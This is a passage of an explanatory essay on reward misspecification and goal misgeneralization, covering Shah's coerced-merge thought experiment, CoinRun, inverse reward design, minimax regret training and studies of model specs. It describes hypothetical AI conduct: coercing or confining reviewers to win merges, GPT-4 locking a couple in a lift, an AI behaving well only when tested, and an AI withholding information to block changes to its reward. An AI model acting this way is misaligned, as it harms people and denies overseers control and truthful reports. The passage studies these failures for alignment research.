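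A plan still can't avoid the missing rewards altogether. Another contributor to the Alignment Forum, where Shah's post appeared, traced some of the confusion to the difference between narrow and general systems. If an AI that answers questions kidnaps people and makes them ask easy questions, its designers may feel that a reward for correct answers was adequate for the task and that the AI should have learned not to kidnap anyone. For an AI that is supposed to act on human values in general, the same reward would be obviously incomplete. The contributor proposed deciding which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the rest of training. Shah's programmers could assign coercion to the reward, which would require specifying the reward for a coerced merge, or to the rest of training, which would require finding the situations in which the AI might resort to coercion.

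## What can be done while the rewards for new situations are unsettled?

If Shah's programmers wanted training to rule out coercion, they could stage a situation before deployment in which the AI could coerce a reviewer, then reward or penalise what it did. They would have to decide what reward a coerced merge should get, but they would decide while free from coercion, and the result would be an ordinary training reward. Other methods leave the reward unsettled and make the system cautious about it, or try to settle it in writing.

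### Training on the new situations

Monster Gridworld, the game with apples, monsters and shields, is a simple example of the first approach. It starts with five of each on a 14-by-14 grid, and each shield is used up when it destroys a monster. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained on 25-step episodes rarely saw the grid without monsters, and it ended up somewhere between always preferring shields to apples and preferring shields only when there were monsters.

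The consequences of chasing shields in a grid without monsters were counterfactual for that agent. The researchers made them part of training by lengthening the episodes to 100 steps, without changing the reward. An agent that kept chasing shields after the last monster had gone missed apples and earned less. Agents trained this way picked up shields in a grid without monsters about as often as an agent that moved at random.

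The new situations don't have to cover everything the system will meet later. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels made the failure much rarer. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. Training only had to place the coin away from the wall often enough for the agent to learn which one mattered.

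But developers can only vary a feature, such as the coin's position, if they think of it. The scheduler that kept booking restaurants for Alice had never worked during a pandemic, and Shah and colleagues list other features that stay fixed throughout the training of today's systems, such as the absence of a major world war, cheap clean water in rich countries, and the fact that quantum computers haven't replaced ordinary ones. Developers can vary a few such features in simulation, but they don't know which ones the system relies on. Shah and colleagues also worry that in a world with many powerful AI systems, one change could make a few of them fail, and those failures would further change the conditions the others face.

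A system can also create new situations by becoming more capable. In another experiment, an agent earned +1 for each tree it chopped on a 10-by-10 grid that started with ten trees. The chance that a new tree grew at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learned continuously, and the grid was never reset. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward, so its experience was equally consistent with "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Then it became skilful enough to fell every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back from zero, the forest never recovered. Training did eventually include the reward for overcutting, but too late to prevent the damage, just as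 a penalty for the first human farm would come too late.

Where developers can use this approach, it answers the counterfactual question, because the new situation now has a recorded reward. The answer still depends on which counterfactual they choose. Programmers who stage a coercion test and score it themselves have chosen the verdict of free and informed reviewers, the third row in the earlier table of counterfactuals. The approach also relies on the AI treating a staged opportunity like a real one. If the AI can tell them apart, it may learn to behave well only in tests.

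### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward function that covers every situation may still deserve trust in only some of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it. A robot that maximises this reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

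The method has the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants, given the particular situations she had in mind when she wrote it. Suppose each route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and its reward is the weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. The engineer wrote the weights $\tilde w$, but the weights she would endorse are $w^*$, which the robot doesn't know.

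The robot then needs a model of how she chose $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she looked for weights that would make the robot behave well in the training world $\tilde M$, and that she was fairly good at this:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features for the routes the robot takes in the training world when it follows $\tilde w$, so $w^* \cdot \tilde\phi$ is how good those routes are by her true standards. $\beta$ measures her skill. At $\beta = 0$ she picks weights at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks some of the best available.

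Bayes' rule turns this round, giving the probability that her true weights are $w$:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the probability the robot assigned to $w$ before it received her reward. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the weights she could have written, so the fraction measures how good her choice was compared with the alternatives.

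The training world contains no lava, so the number of lava squares in $\tilde\phi$ is 0 whatever reward she writes. The weight on lava therefore multiplies zero in both the numerator and every term of $\tilde Z(w)$, and has no effect on the fraction. If the robot's initial beliefs about lava were independent of its beliefs about dirt and grass, seeing her reward doesn't change those beliefs about lava, so the robot learns nothing from the fact that she gave lava no penalty.

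Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, that reaching the target is worth 10, and that each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps and the detour takes eight:

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
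| Around the lava | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the uncertainty the method has just calculated. They instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it takes the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this method on maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5% lava. The method reliably kept the robot out of the lava when the robot could detect each terrain directly. It also helped in a harder version with no lava detector, where the robot received only 50 numbers describing each square. It worked less well when the engineer's reward relied on a classifier that labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

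One of the tests has the same structure as Shah's puzzle. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, some squares looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that followed the written reward literally might go to those squares, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

"Useful" and "merged" are like the two sensors. The four reward functions that fit Shah's story all give 1 to a useful change that a programmer merges, but only half of them give 1 to a useless change that is merged. An AI that planned for the worst of the four would write useful code and get it merged, and would gain nothing from farms full of print statements. Whether it would also avoid farms that merge useful code depends on how it describes the world. If the description includes whether the programmer is free, a captive's merge is unlike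 anything in training, so its worst-case reward is 0. If the description leaves that out, the merge looks just like the ones in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit more generally, saying that the method can't work well unless the robot's initial beliefs give some weight to a reward close to the true one.

Caution can also make the robot miss good things. If we replace the lava in the table with an unfamiliar pot of gold, the robot avoids that too. A cautious robot also needs a standard for what counts as playing safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried setting the value of the starting position to zero, which makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. They also tried setting the value of average behaviour in training to zero, which makes it tend to do what it did before. The second worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled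 the training map, and they expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

Inverse reward design treats CoinRun's reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end as equally likely, other things being equal, because both lead to the same behaviour in the original levels. An agent using this method would be unsure whether to collect a coin in the middle of a level, although nearly everyone agrees that it should. The method ignores the designers' choice of the word "coin", which is evidence of what they intended.

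Asking the designer for more information can reduce the uncertainty. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer to compare candidate reward functions, choosing the comparisons it expects to be most informative about the true one. This did substantially better than the original inverse reward design method in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment. An engineer writing one reward for a grassy field and another for a volcano, for example, would have to consider lava. The method then combines these rewards, treating each as an observation of the same underlying reward.

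Inverse reward design replaces the counterfactual question with the question of what the engineer wanted. Her reward function clearly gives no penalty for lava, but the robot tries to estimate what she wanted and may conclude that it can't tell. This requires a written reward function and a model of the world she had in mind. Shah's programmers, who reward the AI by merging its code, have supplied neither.

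### Asking when the candidates disagree

An AI system can keep several possible rewards under consideration without a model of the designer. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the functions that do well in training and deferring to people where those functions disagree. In practice, developers might train an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, or a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single one.

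Their toy example shows why this would help. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by assigning weights to cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she hates stops, dislikes night flights and prefers to pay less. In those past choices, she twice took a non-stop night flight although a flight with a stop was cheaper. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, but they favour expensive flights at night.

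Suppose the assistant must now choose between two non-stop flights, one by day that costs 4 and one by night that costs 8. The first set of weights scores them −4 and −11, and the second scores them 4 and 10. An assistant that had settled on the second set would book the night flight, which Alice wants less. If it had kept both sets, it would see that they disagree and ask her. When two flights differ only in whether they have a stop, both sets score the non-stop one higher, so the assistant can book it without asking.

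It is hard to decide which candidate reward functions to keep. The ones that fit Shah's story split evenly on every unseen kind of pull request, so an AI that waited for all of them to agree would have to ask about everything new. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring unanimity may be too conservative, and that weighting the candidates by probability makes the result depend heavily on the starting probabilities. A trained ensemble is far smaller than the full set of candidates and its members have similar inductive biases, so they agree more often. That makes it practical, but its members can also share a mistake, as the reward models did when they all gave a high score to a long-winded non-answer.

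An agent might instead ask for help whenever it notices that its situation is unfamiliar, even if it has no candidate rewards to compare. Trinh and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun, where the agent could consult an expert for a penalty. Elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did worse than simply asking for help when a level was taking a long time. This makes sense because a moved coin is made of the same pixels as any other coin, so the levels look familiar even though their meaning has changed.

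When nobody is available to ask, an agent can sometimes stop. Bonagiri and colleagues told language-model agents that they could quit a task and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. With this one added instruction, safety improved by about 0.4 points and helpfulness fell by only 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3. But stopping isn't always safe. A robot that stops halfway through an operation may do more harm than one that carries on.

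An agent that stops before acting doesn't need to know what reward the action would have received. An agent that asks gets new feedback, but this helps only if it asks early enough. If it asks free programmers whether it may confine reviewers, they will say no, and their reply settles what reward a coerced merge should get. If it first builds a farm of confined reviewers and then asks them, their reply is as unreliable as their merges. An AI that already wants to build such farms has a good reason not to ask, so developers would have to train it to ask for help before it acquired that goal.

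### Searching for the situations where goals come apart

Developers can also look for disagreements during training instead of waiting for them in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this for the mouse that may learn to run to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. They measure regret, which is the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would earn in a level and the reward that the agent's policy $\pi$ earns there. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the regret is

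$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that fails only in the few levels where the cheese is away from the corner has a small average regret, but its largest regret can be 1. Training for minimax expected regret is meant to make the largest regret as small as possible. One program learns to act, and another chooses the levels where the first does worst. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the second program keeps choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

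The mouse can see the whole maze, so one policy could in principle have no regret in any level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the best possible is therefore guaranteed to lose at most 0.02 in any level, and at most 0.02 on average in deployment, however common the displaced cheese is there.

Real training only approximates this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on random levels with two methods that favour levels with high estimated regret. Prioritised level replay stores such levels and returns to them, and ACCEL also makes random edits to them. In three kinds of maze, they varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. With the regret-based methods, it learned to go for the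 cheese when the share was 1%, and in some cases at lower shares. In a second maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training already worked at about 1%.

In the third maze, a version of Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when regret was estimated from the agent's own results. Regret depends on how well an agent could have done in a level, and the program estimated this from the best result the agent had ever achieved there. Chests are scarce in the levels that matter, so the agent rarely does well in them by luck, and the program underestimates regret. When the researchers gave ACCEL the best possible result for each level, agents learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every share tested above zero. At zero, they learned it only if ACCEL's edits could create the missing levels.

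The guarantee also takes the reward in rare levels as given, so training for minimax regret could make matters worse in Shah's story. Suppose the developers reward merges, and a simulated office gives the AI a chance to lock the reviewers in. An AI that only writes useful code would get six merges there, and one that locks the reviewers in would get ten. The program that chooses situations would calculate a regret of four merges and keep choosing that office until the AI learned to lock the door. Developers therefore need to answer the counterfactual question before they start this training. The training can then make the AI follow their answer more reliably, whether or not it is a good one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future work could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels, which would bring the method closer to inverse reward design.

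### Writing the rules down in advance

Shah's programmers could try to prevent the dispute with a one-sentence rule that a merge counts only if the programmer was free to refuse it. Some AI companies write much longer sets of rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In Anthropic's original method, a model used such rules to judge which of two answers was better, and those judgements became training feedback. A written rule can therefore imply a reward for situations that nobody has met yet.

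Such a text settles new cases only as far as its readers agree about them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four companies more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs. They scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and found that the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

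They then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The judges found fault with all five answers for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% in a sample where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. When quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that complies with all the rules. For example, when a request for risky information has a plausible research use, the principle of assuming good intentions can conflict with the rules on safety. The Model Spec could also be too loose. When someone asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all the answers, so a reward based on compliance alone wouldn't be higher for the more useful ones.

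The judges often disagreed with each other too. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked for and received a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. If developers had used these judges to supply training rewards, the reward for that answer would have depended on which judge they picked.

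Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be hard, so these figures don't measure how often the Model Spec is unclear in everyday use. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary conversations instead. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Claude's 2023 constitution and asked five open models whether answers in real chats complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that answers should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. Many of these rules were meant for choosing the better of two answers, which may be easier than judging one answer alone.

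He and colleagues also show how an odd reading of a protective rule can lead an AI to confine people. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a deadly virus was spreading, the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were, and a couple who seemed unaware of the order wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety, then let them out later after deciding that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

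To deal with unclear rules, He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from the courts. One was to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. They tried 12 such instructions on the five rules that caused the most disagreement. The judges usually agreed with each other more when given an instruction, though for some rules only a few of the 12 helped.

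The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. To measure disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy, which for two possible verdicts is

$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of judges who think the answer complies. It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. A rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty had an average entropy of 0.265. When a model changed it to say that answers must not "promote or condone" them, the figure fell to 0.027. But an answer that mentions slavery neutrally satisfies the second version and arguably breaks the first. Most of the people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues accept that a rule can produce consistent judgements without matching what its authors intended. The judges in this experiment were also a single model following 12 different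 instructions, and separate models might not have agreed so well.

Written rules therefore settle the counterfactual question where readers agree on what the rules mean, but developers have to interpret them in other cases. For example, the rule about free programmers settles the case of Shah's farms, but developers would still have to decide whether a programmer was free to refuse if the AI had threatened to delete their work, or had spent months persuading them that every merge helped a good cause.

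### Filling the gaps as courts do

Lawyers and economists don't expect a contract to cover everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function likewise has gaps that are routine and largely unavoidable. The people who write it can't foresee every situation, and working out more of them takes time and money. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may look complete, but it includes no exception for a hurricane that destroys the crop, even though neither side would have meant the farmer to deliver in that case.

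Their main example is a robot that gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learns in an empty room, and later someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk around it. Their contract doesn't mention vases, but laws and customs supply terms that it leaves out. The person knows the employer could charge them for the damage or dismiss them, and they would probably feel bad about breaking the vase.

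Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to predict what the surrounding community would condemn, and to count that against an action. They don't propose giving the robot a rule about vases, because the boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to the people waiting for treatment. Their approach replaces the designers' missing reward with a prediction of how other people would react, which is also a counterfactual. This helps because there is far more evidence of how a community reacts to a broken vase, or to the imprisonment of programmers, than of what one team of designers intended. It helps less where the community is divided or has no customs yet.

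When a contract doesn't cover a dispute, a court may ask what the parties would have agreed if they had thought of the problem. This question is very close to asking what reward the programmers would have given, and it is incomplete in the same way, because the answer can depend on what the parties knew and which of them was in the stronger position. Courts can still decide because they have the authority to choose, and people can use earlier rulings to predict the choice. A captive who signs a contract under duress can normally have it set aside, so a judge would be unlikely to treat a merge in the farms as approval.

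AI developers have few equivalents to the ways courts settle unclear rules. He et al. note that the published methods for training on a constitution don't include precedents, appeals or a record of what a rule's writers had in mind. The chat room where InstructGPT's labellers could ask researchers about hard cases served a similar purpose on a small scale. A developer could go further by naming someone to rule on such cases, publishing the rulings, and training later models on them.

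Economists have also studied what to do when a contract can reward only part of a job. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. The garage may do better with a weaker incentive, even though it can count repairs accurately. By the same reasoning, Shah's programmers could make merges a smaller part of the reward. That would reduce what the AI could gain from a coerced merge, though it wouldn't settle what such a merge is worth.

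People sometimes leave a gap in a contract on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. OpenAI did something similar with InstructGPT when it put off deciding which requests the model should refuse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this is riskier with a very capable AI, which might withhold information to stop its designers from rewriting its reward. Leaving a gap also works only if the designers can still change the reward when the gap starts to matter, and the programmers in the farms no longer can.
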